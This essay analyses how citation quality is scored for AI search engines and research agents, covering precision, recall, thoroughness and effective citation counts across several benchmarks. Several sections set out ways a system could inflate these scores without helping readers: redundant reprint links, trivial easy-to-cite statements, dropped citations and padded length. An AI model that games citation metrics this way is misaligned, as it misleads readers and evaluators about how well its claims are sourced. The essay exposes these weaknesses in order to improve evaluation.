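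*CiteEval* (2025) handles missing citations more explicitly by asking evaluators to rate citations in two ways. One rating covers every statement that needs a source and penalises any that lack one. The other ignores uncited statements, on the grounds that some readers look only at sentences with links.

*MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark for long answers to questions about images, scores each citation on the same three levels as TREC. It averages the citations within each sentence and then averages the sentences. In answer A, three cited sentences score 100% and one scores zero, so the result is 75% if the uncited sentence is left out. Answer B also gets 75%, because four good copies in a sentence average the same as one, so the padding no longer changes the score.

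The TREC evaluations reach the same result for another reason. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, illustrate their scores with a three-sentence answer. One sentence is fully supported by its cited passage, another is partly supported, and the third has no citation. Full support earns 1 point and partial support earns 0.5, for a total of 1.5. Dividing by the two citations gives a weighted precision of 0.75, and dividing by the three sentences gives a weighted recall of 0.5.

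As in 2024, the judges looked only at the first passage cited for each sentence, so B would score the same as A. Precision and recall therefore have the same numerator and differ only in whether the denominator includes uncited sentences. Thakur and colleagues note that the two scores are identical if every sentence has a citation. About half of the 2025 submissions have the same figure for both. One that doesn't, *grilllab-gpt45-gen*, had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.31, which implies that about four in ten of its sentences had no citation.

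This recall is also stricter than the 2023 audit's for sentences that need two pages for full support, which can get only half a point because the judges see just one of the pages. It is looser for sentences with only partial support, which get half a point here but would get none from Liu and colleagues.

### Citation thoroughness

Recall asks whether each statement has enough support. DeepTRACE, the audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, uses a different partner for accuracy, called citation thoroughness. They build two tables for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every source that the system lists. The citation matrix has a 1 wherever a statement cites a source. The factual support matrix has a 1 wherever a source supports a statement, whether or not the answer cites it there. Then

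citation accuracy = cells with a 1 in both tables ÷ cells with a 1 in the citation matrix

citation thoroughness = cells with a 1 in both tables ÷ cells with a 1 in the support matrix

In one worked example, an answer has seven citations, of which four are correct. Its statements and sources form ten pairs in which the source supports the statement. Citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%, and citation thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%.

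Thoroughness counts links, while recall counts statements. If three listed sources support a statement, the answer needs all three links to score 100% on thoroughness, although one is enough for recall. If no listed source supports a statement, its row in the support matrix is empty and doesn't affect thoroughness. Answer A would therefore score 100% on thoroughness if each of its good pages supported only the statement that cites it and the bad page supported nothing, even though two of its five statements would lack support.

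Answer B shows how measuring thoroughness can encourage redundant citations. Suppose its nine reprints are separate pages and the press release contains all three supported facts. Each reprint then supports three statements, which makes 27 possible links, and the three original links bring the total to 30. B has 12 of these, so its thoroughness is only 40%. The system could raise this to 100% by attaching every reprint to every supported statement. Then 30 of its 33 citations would be good, raising its accuracy to 91%, but the reader could still confirm only three statements.

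In the DeepTRACE results, thoroughness ranged from 9% for Perplexity's deep research mode to 88% for GPT-5's. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues seem to regard thoroughness as less important than accuracy, since they call thoroughness acceptable from 50% but accuracy only from 90%. None of the systems reached 90% accuracy.

### The 2023 audit

Liu and colleagues tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023. They sent each engine 1,450 queries, including old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. They paid 34 people to judge the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the engines' statements, and 74.5% of citations supported the statement they were attached to.

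The averages conceal large differences. F1 in this table is calculated from each engine's average accuracy and recall.

| Engine | Accuracy | Recall | F1 | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 0.71 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 0.70 | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 72.7% | 68.7% | 0.71 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 0.19 | 4.62 |

YouChat, whose answers often had no citations, accounts for much of the low average recall. The other three engines averaged 65% recall. Those three have nearly equal F1 scores, although Bing Chat's links were much more reliable than the other two engines' and it left more of its statements without full support. A reader who intends to check every link might reasonably choose a different engine from one who wants a source for every sentence, and the F1 scores don't help either reader choose.

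Liu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.96 between citation accuracy and perceived usefulness. The engines with the least accurate citations seemed the most useful to raters, who judged usefulness without seeing the citations. The paper doesn't state how many data points the correlation rests on, but the four pairs of averages in the table give −0.955, so it apparently rests on four, one for each engine. With so few points, a 95% confidence interval runs from almost −1 to about zero. The usefulness ratings also span only 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and the engines differed in many other ways. The result is a reason to look for a trade-off between citation accuracy and usefulness, but it doesn't establish one.

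They attribute this to copying. An engine that copies a sentence from a page can hardly misrepresent that page, but the sentence may not answer the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, which were accurately cited but of little use. Bing Chat's text was also the closest to its sources among the four engines. Across the engines, closeness to the source correlated with accuracy (r = 0.80), though this too seems to rest on four data points.

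### How a system can score well without being useful

A controlled test by Gao and colleagues gives better evidence about copying. For each ASQA question, they used the top-ranked search passage as the answer and cited that passage as its source. These answers scored 99.4% for both citation recall and precision, while ChatGPT's ordinary answers scored 73.6% for recall. Answers using only the passage's first two sentences scored 98.7% for both, but contained 19% of the expected facts, compared with 40% for ChatGPT's answers. Because citation scores alone would have ranked the worst answers near the top, ALCE also scores correctness and fluency.

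At TREC in 2025, human judges gave the highest support score, 0.84, to a submission called *no-llm-refined*. It included only 6% of the essential facts, the lowest share among the 20 submissions whose content people scored by hand. Upadhyay and colleagues don't describe how it worked, but the name suggests that it took text from the sources without having a language model write the answer. *Kun-Third* included the most essential facts, 39%, but its support score was only 0.36.

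These are extreme cases. There was no general trade-off between content and support, as the correlation between them across those 20 submissions was close to zero. Several submissions scored poorly on support without having especially good content.

Citing less is an even easier way to raise accuracy. If answer A kept one good link and dropped all the others, its accuracy would rise from 75% to 100%, but its recall would fall to 20% and its F1 to 0.33. An evaluator who reports only accuracy would miss that decline. In DeepResearch Bench, GPT-4.1 with web search had an accuracy of 88%, against 78% for OpenAI's deep research agent, but gave fewer than five supported citations per task. The two percentages therefore describe very different amounts of evidence, though GPT-4.1's low count doesn't show an attempt to raise its accuracy.

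A system can also choose which statements to cite. In a report about the factory, a page confirming that Leipzig is in Germany is much easier to find than one confirming what the factory will cost taxpayers. If the system cites only the easy statement, it protects its accuracy but lowers its recall.

However, measuring recall doesn't stop a system from raising its scores with easy statements that the answer didn't need, because none of the formulas account for whether a statement was worth making. If answer A had five more sentences such as "Leipzig is in Germany", each with one good source, its accuracy would rise to 8 of 9 (89%), its recall to 8 of 10 (80%) and its F1 to 0.84. That F1 is higher than the 0.80 of answer C, which gave the reader three new facts about the factory.

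Developers can raise scores by selecting answers that score well. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On the ASQA answers that people also judged, this raised recall by 8.6 points on the automatic measure but only 4.6 points in the human ratings. On ELI5, the gains were 10.2 and 8.9 points. Selection did improve the citations, but part of the apparent gain came from picking answers whose recall the judge model had overestimated.

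### Different measures under the same name

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put the citation accuracy of deep research agents at 40% to 80%. This range excludes GPT-5 with ordinary web search, which scored 31%, because it isn't a deep research mode. The lower limit seems to come from Google's Gemini, whose accuracy is 40.3% in the paper's text but 50.3% in its results table. If the table is right, the range is 50% to 79%.

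Both versions are hard to reconcile with DeepResearch Bench, which tested some of the same products a few months earlier:

| Deep research product | DeepResearch Bench | DeepTRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 90% | 58% |
| Google Gemini | 81% | 50% (40% in the text) |
| OpenAI | 78% | 79% |

OpenAI's agent has the lowest accuracy of the three in one study and the highest in the other. The companies may have changed their products between the studies, and OpenAI had moved to GPT-5. The studies also differ in almost every aspect of their method. Du and colleagues used 100 research tasks written by specialists. More than half of the 303 DeepTRACE questions are about controversies, and some presuppose an answer, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Du and colleagues merged repeated facts and used Gemini-2.5-Flash as the judge, while the DeepTRACE audit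 used GPT-5 as the judge. Nobody has scored the same reports with both methods, so we can't tell how much of the 32-point gap for Perplexity comes from the product.

The choice of questions alone can change measured precision considerably. In the 2023 audit, the four engines averaged 81.5% precision on Google searches that have both a short answer and a supporting paragraph on Wikipedia, but 67.8% on the Oxford essay questions. All four would have scored higher on a benchmark made only of factual questions.

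The TREC 2025 support scores are lower still. Weighted precision ranged from 0.03 to 0.84 across the 55 submissions that people judged, with a median of 0.44. These scores are not good evidence that the systems cite less accurately than the commercial products in the other studies, because the TREC judges checked each whole sentence against a single short passage, and the scores cover just 17 questions, each several sentences long. Comparisons among the submissions are much safer, because the questions, documents and rules were the same for all of them.

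Citation precision sometimes measures relevance rather than support. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025), which covers reports written from foreign-language documents, defines it as the share of citations that lead to a document relevant to the topic. By this definition, a page about the battery factory could count even if it didn't support the sentence that cites it, while a page about Leipzig's history could support its sentence and still not count. The best systems scored only about 0.3.

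Other benchmarks compare citations with an answer key, a fixed list of the passages that the system should have cited. Precision is then the share of the system's citations that appear on the list. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines this method on long illustrated documents, which often state a fact more than once. For example, a chart and a sentence may give the same sales figure. If the key lists only the chart, a system that cites the sentence is marked wrong even though the citation is valid. The study found 71 passages or images that supported a fact but were missing from the key, and 63% of them were of a different type from the listed evidence, such as text instead of an image. A system that mostly cites text could therefore score worse than one that mostly cites charts, even if every citation from both were correct.

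## The effective citation count

The effective citation count is the number of citations that support their claims. Du and colleagues report it in DeepResearch Bench alongside citation accuracy, which divides that number by the total number of citations. If every citation supports its claim, a report with one citation and a report with a hundred both have an accuracy of 100%, but their effective citation counts are 1 and 100.

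### How DeepResearch Bench computes it

The benchmark's 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, cover 22 fields. To decide how many tasks each field should get, Du and colleagues gathered 96,147 questions people had asked a chatbot with web search. A language model picked out the 44,019 that called for several rounds of searching and a written report, and sorted them by field. PhD holders and senior practitioners then wrote the tasks.

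The count comes from the judge model's verdicts on the statement-source pairs:

effective citations = supported statement-source pairs in all reports ÷ number of tasks

If a system's reports on three tasks contain 40, 11 and 0 supported pairs, its effective citation count is 51 ÷ 3 = 17. One very long report can raise this average a lot. Over 100 tasks, a report with 1,000 supported pairs would add 10 to the count, although it would weigh no more than any other report in the average accuracy.

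Du and colleagues write that merging duplicates leaves each factual claim in the data only once, but their rule merges duplicates only within a single web address. The count therefore equals neither the number of sourced facts nor the number of sources, since a fact supported by five different pages adds five and fifty facts from one page add fifty.

The definition has not changed since. The version Du and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026 has the same formulas, and the benchmark's software guide listed the same steps as of June 2026. But in May 2026 they replaced their judge models because Google was about to withdraw the one that scored report quality. GPT-5.4-mini now checks the citations.

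The citation judge also extracts the statements, so a new judge can change how many pairs a report has as well as how many pass. Counts from before and after the switch are not comparable, and the project keeps the two sets of judges' results on separate leaderboards. Its announcement compares three candidates for the quality judge with human ratings of 200 reports, but includes no such comparison for the citation judge.

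### The value of one more citation

Take a report with *n* citations, of which *s* support their statements, so that its accuracy is *a* = *s*/*n*. The system can add one more citation, which has a probability *p* of being judged supported. On average, this has two effects:

change in the count = *p*

change in accuracy = (*p* − *a*) ÷ (*n* + 1)

An extra citation raises the count if *p* is above zero, but it raises accuracy only if *p* is above the report's current accuracy, *a*. If *p* is between zero and *a*, the citation raises the count and lowers accuracy.

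The effect can be large. An agent might write a report with 50 citations, 40 of them good, and have another 50 pages it has barely read. If each of those pages has a one-in-five chance of supporting the statement it would be cited for, citing them all raises the expected number of good citations from 40 to 50 but lowers the expected accuracy from 80% to 50%. The reader gets 10 more good citations but has to sort through 40 more bad ones.

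A developer who cared only about the count would attach every page with any chance of passing. Because of the judge errors described earlier, that includes pages with no relevant evidence. If the judge wrongly accepts 8% of bad pairs, such a page has a *p* of 0.08.

A developer who cared only about accuracy would go to the opposite extreme and delete all but the citations most likely to be accurate. Neither extreme suits readers, who want a link wherever the evidence is worth the time it takes to open the page. The effective citation count does not account for that time.

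In the battery factory example, answer A has an effective citation count of 3, B has 12 and C has 6. B is padded, but its count is twice that of C, which has three new facts. Each good reprint in B adds as much to the count as each new sourced fact in C, so C would need six more such facts to match B.

### Other ways to raise the count

The simplest way to raise the effective citation count is to write more. A report that is twice as long, with good citations at the same density, has twice the count. Du and colleagues let the web-search chatbots they tested write up to 36,000 tokens, roughly 27,000 English words, and the score does not adjust for length. *WebWeaver* (2025) presents a research agent with one of the highest published counts, 200.75 effective citations per report. Its reports average 26,127 tokens, so it has about 7.7 effective citations per 1,000 tokens.

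Splitting facts more finely also helps raise the count, since a page that gives both the opening year and the number of jobs can add one supported pair or two, depending on whether the two facts are split. In DeepResearch Bench, the judge splits the facts, so a system can influence the splitting only through its writing style, for example by listing short sentences with one fact and one link each.

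Easy but unnecessary statements, such as "Leipzig is in Germany", raise the count just as they raise accuracy and recall. A system can also raise the count by restating a fact with a small change. The judge merges two statements only if they describe exactly the same fact, so "the factory will open in 2028" and "production will begin in 2028" may well be counted as two pairs even if the same line of a press release supports both.

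The count can be misleading even when an agent isn't gaming it. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists typical failures of such agents. In one, the agent relies on a single source, often one it found early, or overlooks other sources that contradict it. A factory report drawn entirely from the company's press release could still have a high count, because the release supports every statement taken from it. In another, the agent lacks evidence for a required part of the report and writes it from memory. If it adds no citation to that passage, the count doesn't change, because the calculation excludes uncited statements.

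### The results of 2025

Du and colleagues published their first results in June 2025, from reports they collected in April and May, and a revised table in July. The estimates of unsupported citations below come from dividing each effective citation count by the citation accuracy, which gives the approximate number of citations per report, and then subtracting the effective count.

| System | June: effective citations | June: accuracy | June: unsupported (estimate) | July: effective citations | July: accuracy | July: unsupported (estimate) |
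|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 111.21 | 81.44% | 25 | 165.34 | 78.30% | 46 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 40.79 | 77.96% | 12 | 39.79 | 75.01% | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 32.48 | 93.68% | 2 | 24.51 | 87.32% | 4 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 31.26 | 90.24% | 3 | 31.20 | 82.63% | 7 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 8.15 | 83.59% | 2 | 8.58 | 73.08% | 3 |
| GPT-4o with search | 4.79 | 88.41% | 1 | 5.05 | 86.63% | 1 |
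| Doubao Deep Research | not tested | not tested | not tested | 52.62 | 52.86% | 47 |

In June, Gemini's reports averaged about 137 citations, and Perplexity's averaged 35. Perplexity had the higher accuracy, but Gemini gave readers three and a half times as many supported citations and about seven times as many unsupported ones. Checking every link in one Gemini report, at a minute each, would take more than two hours. Most readers will check a handful, and for them accuracy matters more than the count, because accuracy is roughly the chance that the next link they open will support the claim.

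These estimates are rough because the benchmark averages accuracy by task. If one report has 100 citations, 50 of them good, and another has 10 that are all good, the average effective citation count is 30 and the average accuracy is 75%. Dividing 30 by 0.75 suggests 40 citations per report, 10 of them bad. The reports actually average 55 citations, 25 of them bad. The method underestimates the number of bad citations if a system's reports with the most citations are its least accurate, and overestimates it in the opposite case.

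Doubao, an agent from the Chinese company ByteDance, shows how the count can mislead when read alone. In July it ranked second among the agents, ahead of OpenAI's. By the same rough method, its reports had about 46 more citations than OpenAI's, but only 13 of those (28%) were supported. Those 13 put Doubao ahead on the count, while the low support rate among the extra citations left it well behind on accuracy. Gemini's extra citations were better supported when it led Perplexity in June. It had roughly 100 more, and about 78% of them had support.

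Gemini's count rose by 54 citations, or nearly half, in the few weeks between the two tables, while those of OpenAI and Perplexity hardly changed. That increase is larger than the count of any other agent tested in June. The July announcement mentions upgrades to the evaluation but doesn't explain the increase. Accuracy fell by 3 to 11 points for all four agents that appear in both tables.

Du and colleagues ask readers of the July table to interpret its citation scores with caution and use them "for reference purposes only", because the service they use to fetch pages sometimes fails or returns different text from what the agent saw. Such failures take more off the citation count when a report cites more pages. If one in ten good links fails to load and the evaluator counts it as unsupported, a report with 200 good links loses 20 from its count and one with 10 loses 1, though both lose a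 tenth of their accuracy.

### Scores published since

Several groups have since published counts for newer systems or repeated the test under other conditions.

| System | Tasks | Effective citations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebWeaver with Claude Sonnet 4 | original | 200.75 | 93.37% |
| WebWeaver with Qwen3-235B | original | 166.73 | 78.25% |
| WebWeaver with GPT-oss-120b | original | 64.88 | 66.14% |
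| WebWeaver with Qwen3-30B | original | 26.74 | 25.00% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research with GPT-5 | original | 21.06 | 32.94% |
| AFM | rewritten | 83.64 | 23.80% |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | rewritten | 76.58 | 65.98% |
| Gemini Deep Research | rewritten | 48.38 | 57.09% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | rewritten | 29.31 | 5.25% |

The best version of WebWeaver has a higher count and a higher accuracy than any agent in the 2025 tables. By the rough estimate above, about 14 of its 215 citations per report were unsupported. *WebWeaver* attributes the high count to the way the agent plans. The agent searches, drafts an outline, and then searches again for evidence the outline lacks, revising the outline about twice per report. Each section of the outline lists the numbers of the relevant pages, and the agent consults only those pages when it writes that section.

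The agent saved an average of 112 pages per task, so each page it cited must have supplied nearly two supported pairs on average, or more if it didn't cite them all. The 200 effective citations therefore count some sources more than once. The agent's language model also made a large difference. With Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, the same design produced 27 supported citations and about 80 unsupported ones per report.

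For *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025), seven experts expanded the benchmark's brief questions into longer instructions that specify details such as length, format and scope. On these rewritten tasks, OpenAI's agent had a much higher effective citation count than Google's, the reverse of their order in the 2025 tables. The products may have changed in the meantime, but instructions about length will also affect a count that depends on length.

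The OPPO team call the count "citation reliability", which is misleading. AFM, an open-source model, has the highest count in their table, although fewer than a quarter of its citations passed. If its figures are accurate, its average report contains about 268 unsupported citations.

These figures probably shouldn't be taken at face value, because the Perplexity result in the same table is hard to believe. Perplexity averaged 29.31 supported citations over 100 tasks, or 2,931 in all. Its average accuracy was 5.25%, so the 100 accuracies add up to 5.25. A report's supported citations equal its accuracy times its number of citations, so at least one report must have had 558 or more citations (2,931 ÷ 5.25). Perplexity's reports averaged about 38 in July. Perhaps the team averaged accuracy over all the reports but the count only over those with citations the software could read. If so, AFM's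 count may be inflated in the same way.

Newer agents are usually compared on report quality instead of effective citations. A judge model compares each report with a reference report on comprehensiveness, depth, readability and how well it follows the instructions, and a score of 50 means that the two are equally good. When Du and colleagues announced new entrants in March and April 2026, they gave only the quality scores, the highest of which was 57.00 for Xiaoyi DeepResearch. *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (2026) also compares its agent with rivals on report quality.

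A quality score can't replace a citation score, because the evaluators remove the citations before the judge reads the report. The WebWeaver version with 25% citation accuracy scored 46.77 for quality, slightly above OpenAI's agent at 46.45. LangChain's agent scored 50.60, above Gemini's 49.71 in the same table, although it had an eighth as many supported citations and less than half the accuracy.

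### The case for counting

Despite its faults, the count measures how many supported citations a report contains, which accuracy does not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search had the highest accuracy of the 16 systems in the June table, at 94%, but the lowest score for report quality. GPT-4o with search and GPT-4.1 both had high accuracy but fewer than five supported citations per report. A ranking by accuracy alone would put all three above Gemini and OpenAI's agent.

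Du and colleagues point out that Gemini led on both the effective citation count and the comprehensiveness of its reports. Across the 16 systems, the rank correlation between the count and comprehensiveness, calculated from their table, is 0.68, where 1 would mean the same order. Between citation accuracy and comprehensiveness it is −0.29, which is not clearly different from zero with so few systems. The count is therefore a better guide than accuracy to which agents cover a subject broadly.

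The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Longer reports tend to cover more and to have more citations, so length alone could produce it. The reference reports also came from Gemini's agent, which may have raised Gemini's quality scores. Developers had little reason to make the systems in the table pad their citations, because the benchmark didn't exist when they built them. The correlation could weaken once developers start to optimise the count.

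The count also has a practical advantage over accuracy because a system can never raise the count by deleting citations. Each point represents a page that, according to the judge, supports something in the report.

### Alternative counts

An evaluator could keep the idea of counting but change what counts. The table compares several options on the three battery factory answers.

| Score | A | B (A with more links) | C (A with three new sourced facts) |
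|---|---|---|---|
| Effective citations | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| Distinct supported statements | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Supported minus unsupported citations | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| At most two citations counted per statement | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Effective citations per statement | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.75 |
| Count and accuracy together | 3 at 75% | 12 at 80% | 6 at 86% |

**Distinct supported statements.** Counting each supported statement once, however many pages support it, puts C first and gives B no advantage over A. It also comes closest to the purpose Du and colleagues give for merging duplicates. The judge would have to check for repeated facts across the whole report instead of within each page's citations, which takes more work but doesn't require a new method.

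However, counting statements gives no credit for a second, independent source for a disputed claim. An evaluator who wants to give some credit for corroboration could award one point for a statement's first good source, half a point for the second, a quarter for the third and so on. B would then score 5.6 and C would still be ahead with 6, though B's extra points would come from reprints that corroborate nothing. Counting statements also does not discount trivial ones, and splitting a statement into smaller ones still raises the score.

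If an evaluator subtracts *k* points for each unsupported citation, adding a citation with probability *p* of being supported changes the expected score by *p* − *k*(1 − *p*). This is positive only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three points and 90% for nine. The evaluator can therefore choose how reliable a citation must be before adding it raises the expected score. Unlike the threshold for raising accuracy, this one doesn't depend on how good the rest of the report is.

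A one-point penalty would have put OpenAI's agent ahead of Doubao's in July, at about 27 to 6. It would not put C ahead of B, because B's extra links are mostly good. That would require a penalty of more than three points, which would push A's score below zero.

**A cap on citations per statement** limits how far padding can raise the count, and it reduces checking if the evaluator skips the surplus citations. The 2024 TREC evaluation in effect had a cap of one, because its judges looked only at the first citation in each sentence. With that cap, the three answers get 3, 3 and 6, provided that each statement's good source comes first. With a cap of two, B draws level with C, and with a cap of three, the limit that Gao and colleagues set for their benchmark, B leads again with 9. Only a very tight cap keeps B below C, and such a cap gives no more credit for corroboration than a count of statements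 does.

A length limit would stop a system from raising its count by writing more text, but not by adding links, which take up almost no room. With a limit of five statements, C would have had to drop three of its eight and could have scored 5, while B would still have scored 12. Dividing the count by the number of statements has the same weakness, and B's score goes from double C's to more than triple. Length limits make sense for comparing systems that write reports of very different sizes, but only with a count that ignores extra links to the same fact.

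DeepResearch Bench already reports citation accuracy alongside the effective citation count, which exposes padding with bad links. A reader who sees Doubao's 53% accuracy next to its count of 53 will hesitate to rank it above OpenAI's agent. Reporting both scores doesn't expose padding with good links, because B is ahead of A on both.

Reporting the number of distinct supported statements alongside the total number of citations would be more informative, because it would show that B uses 15 links to support the same three statements that A supports with 4. Neither number measures whether the statements matter. To judge that, an evaluator needs some idea of what a good report should contain. DeepResearch Bench II, a follow-up that Du and colleagues released in February 2026, checks reports against 9,430 yes-or-no criteria drawn from articles by experts. The criteria cover the information in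 a report, its analysis and its presentation. B would score the same as A on the information criteria because the two answers have the same text, and C would score higher only if the criteria included its new facts.

No published result shows how much difference these repairs would make for real systems. Gemini's 111 effective citations in June 2025 could have covered 100 separate facts, or 40 with several sources each. Since July 2025 the project has made the raw reports and scores public, so anyone willing to pay for the judge model could recount the citations.

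## Whether searching and citing more lowers accuracy

Systems that cite a lot score higher on effective citation count, which would be bad for readers if citing more made the citations less accurate. Onweller and colleagues conclude that it does, and that long searches make the problem worse. Their study tests this directly, but its key experiment seems to rest on very few reports, and other systems cite heavily without losing accuracy.

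### Fourteen models and three checks

Researchers set up 14 language models as research agents with web search and gave them questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. They then checked each statement against the source cited for it in three ways. A program tested whether the link opened. A judge model decided whether the page was about the same topic as the statement, and whether it supported the statement's facts, numbers and dates.

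| Models | Questions answered with citations | Working links | Relevant pages | Supported pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (5) | 83–97% | 97–99% | 84–96% | 52–77% |
| OpenAI (4) | 100% | 97–100% | 87–94% | 39–59% |
| Google (2) | 90–100% | 94–95% | 81–83% | 45–49% |
| Open models (3) | 17–40% | 81–100% | 61–69% | 24–51% |

Nearly all the links from the three companies' models worked, and most led to relevant pages, but far fewer led to pages that supported the statement. For GPT-5.4, 94% of the pages were relevant and only 48% supported the statement. A reader who sees that a linked page is on the right topic therefore still knows little about whether it contains the evidence.

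The judge received at most 5,000 characters of each page for the relevance check. Onweller and colleagues don't say whether they also shortened pages for the fact check. If they did, evidence further down a page would have counted as missing, and the true support rates would be higher than reported. They reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand to calibrate the fact check but give no agreement rate.

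The paper also infers a trade-off between quantity and accuracy, because OpenAI's models cited the most and had lower support than Anthropic's best. This comparison can't isolate the effect of citing more, since the models differ in many other ways. The companies' ranges also overlap, with GPT-5.2 having higher support (59%) than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (52%). The paper gives the total number of cited statements only for GPT-5 Mini (1,272), so readers can't check whether the models that cited more were generally less accurate.

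Each model probably answered about 30 questions, although the paper mentions 130. All 14 success rates are multiples of 1/30, and a success rate of 83.3% would require 108.3 successes out of 130.

### Raising the limit on tool calls

Onweller and colleagues tested whether longer searches cause errors by running GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with different limits on tool calls (single actions such as running a search).

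| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4: supported | GPT-5.4: fewest pairs that fit | Claude Opus 4.6: supported | Claude Opus 4.6: fewest pairs that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 14 | 80.0% | 5 |
| 10 | 45.9% | 98 | 74.4% | 39 |
| 30 | 43.0% | 135 | 69.2% | 13 |
| 50 | 38.0% | 142 | 61.2% | 49 |
| 70 | 35.5% | 107 | 61.7% | 47 |
| 100 | 37.2% | 43 | 58.7% | 46 |
| 150 | 16.7% | 120 | 57.9% | 19 |

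The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% at every limit, and only support declined. Support fell by an average of 42 percentage points, which the paper reports as 42%. It fell by 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 points for Claude, or 79% and 28% of their starting values.

The paper doesn't give the number of pairs behind these percentages. The "fewest pairs" columns show the smallest number that would produce the published results on all three checks. For example, GPT-5.4's 78.6% could be 11 pairs out of 14, and Claude's 80% could be four out of five. The real numbers may be larger, but if GPT-5.4 answered 30 questions in the main test, it averaged about 72 pairs per report. Some of these percentages could therefore come from one or two reports.

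With samples that small, Claude's decline could easily be chance. GPT-5.4's decline is too large for that if the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same report share a topic and often a source, so one bad report could lower the result for a whole setting. The scores also differ in the main test, where GPT-5.4 had 47.7% support, better than at any limit from 10 upwards, and Claude had 54.2%, worse than at any limit. Something besides the limit must have affected the scores, perhaps the choice of questions.

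Onweller and colleagues suggest that the model's attention is spread over too many sources. A model that draws on more passages is more likely to mix them up and attribute a fact to the wrong page. If that is the main cause, many of the unsupported statements should be supported by another page that the agent read, but the study didn't check this. GPT-5.4's support fell by 33 points between limits of 2 and 10 calls, but by only 9 points between 10 and 100. This difference is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the permitted calls the agent made.

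Longer searches may also change what an agent writes. With two tool calls, it may cite only a few facts that are easy to confirm, and with ten it may attempt more detail. If the smallest counts in the table are right and the number of questions was the same, GPT-5.4 went from 11 supported pairs to 45 as its accuracy fell from 79% to 46%. A reader might well prefer the less accurate result with more supported pairs. At the limit of 150, though, it would have had only 20 supported pairs out of 120, so both its accuracy and its number of supported pairs would have been lower than with 45 out of 98.

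The scoring method could also produce a decline, because it treats each citation as covering the uncited sentences before it as well as its own. If longer reports put more uncited sentences from other sources before each link, measured support would fall even though the links are no worse.

### Results from other systems

Li, Zeng and colleagues (*ReportBench*, 2025) found that a much longer reference list can contain hardly any more of the papers experts chose. They had a language model turn 100 published survey papers into research requests, gave the requests to several systems, and compared the papers each system cited with the survey's own reference list.

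| | Google's agent | OpenAI's agent |
|---|---|---|
| References per report | 32.42 | 9.89 |
| Share of references on the experts' list (precision) | 14.5% | 38.5% |
| Share of the experts' list found (recall) | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Cited statements per report | 96.2 | 88.2 |
| Cited statements that match their source | 72.9% | 78.9% |

Multiplying the number of references by precision gives roughly 4.7 matches per report for Google's agent and 3.8 for OpenAI's. Google's agent therefore listed about 22 more references per report than OpenAI's and had about one more match. Li and colleagues call this over-generation of citations.

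But precision here measures overlap with an answer key rather than whether sources support the statements. The two agents differ by only 6 percentage points in the share of statements that match their source. The answer key is also flawed, because *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) finds that researchers systematically cite papers for reasons other than their topic. In the same study, a search that followed references from paper to paper found about ten times as much of the listed literature as an ordinary keyword search, so searching further can help.

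*ReportBench* also contains evidence against a general trade-off between citing more and citing accurately. Li and colleagues tested the models behind both agents with ordinary search tools and at most five tool calls. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced about 7 cited statements per report, and 59% matched their source. Google's agent, built on the same model, produced 96, and 73% matched. OpenAI's o3 produced 16, of which 31% matched, while the agent built on it produced 88, of which 79% matched. Both agents cited far more than the plain models and did so more accurately, although they differ from those models in more than the amount of searching.

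*DR Tulu* compares several systems on ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark of computer science questions, and finds no sign that those that cite more have lower precision.

| System | Citations per answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 8.6 | 68.5% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5 with search | 28.1 | 67.8% | 45.6% |
| DR Tulu | 35.8 | 90.5% | 71.6% |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 61.2 | 92.4% | 81.2% |
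| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 77.4% | 43.1% |

The comparison may favor DR Tulu, because the judge checked its citations against excerpts that DR Tulu supplied but checked OpenAI's against whole web pages. The same researchers varied DR Tulu's limit on tool calls from 1 to 15. Overall quality mostly stopped improving at about five calls, with occasional gains up to ten. They don't report a sharp drop like GPT-5.4's, but they measured overall quality and used much lower limits.

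The best version of WebWeaver is another counterexample, with about 215 citations per report and 93% accuracy. It consults only the relevant pages for each section it writes. Hirsch and colleagues changed Nvidia's AI-Q in a similar way, replacing notes that combined several sources with extracts from single documents. Citation precision rose from 88% to 94% and recall from 65% to 70%, with no clear change in report quality. The standard errors were 2 to 4 points, so the size of the gains is uncertain. Still, the result fits the idea that models mix up sources, and it suggests that developers can reduce these errors without making agents search less.

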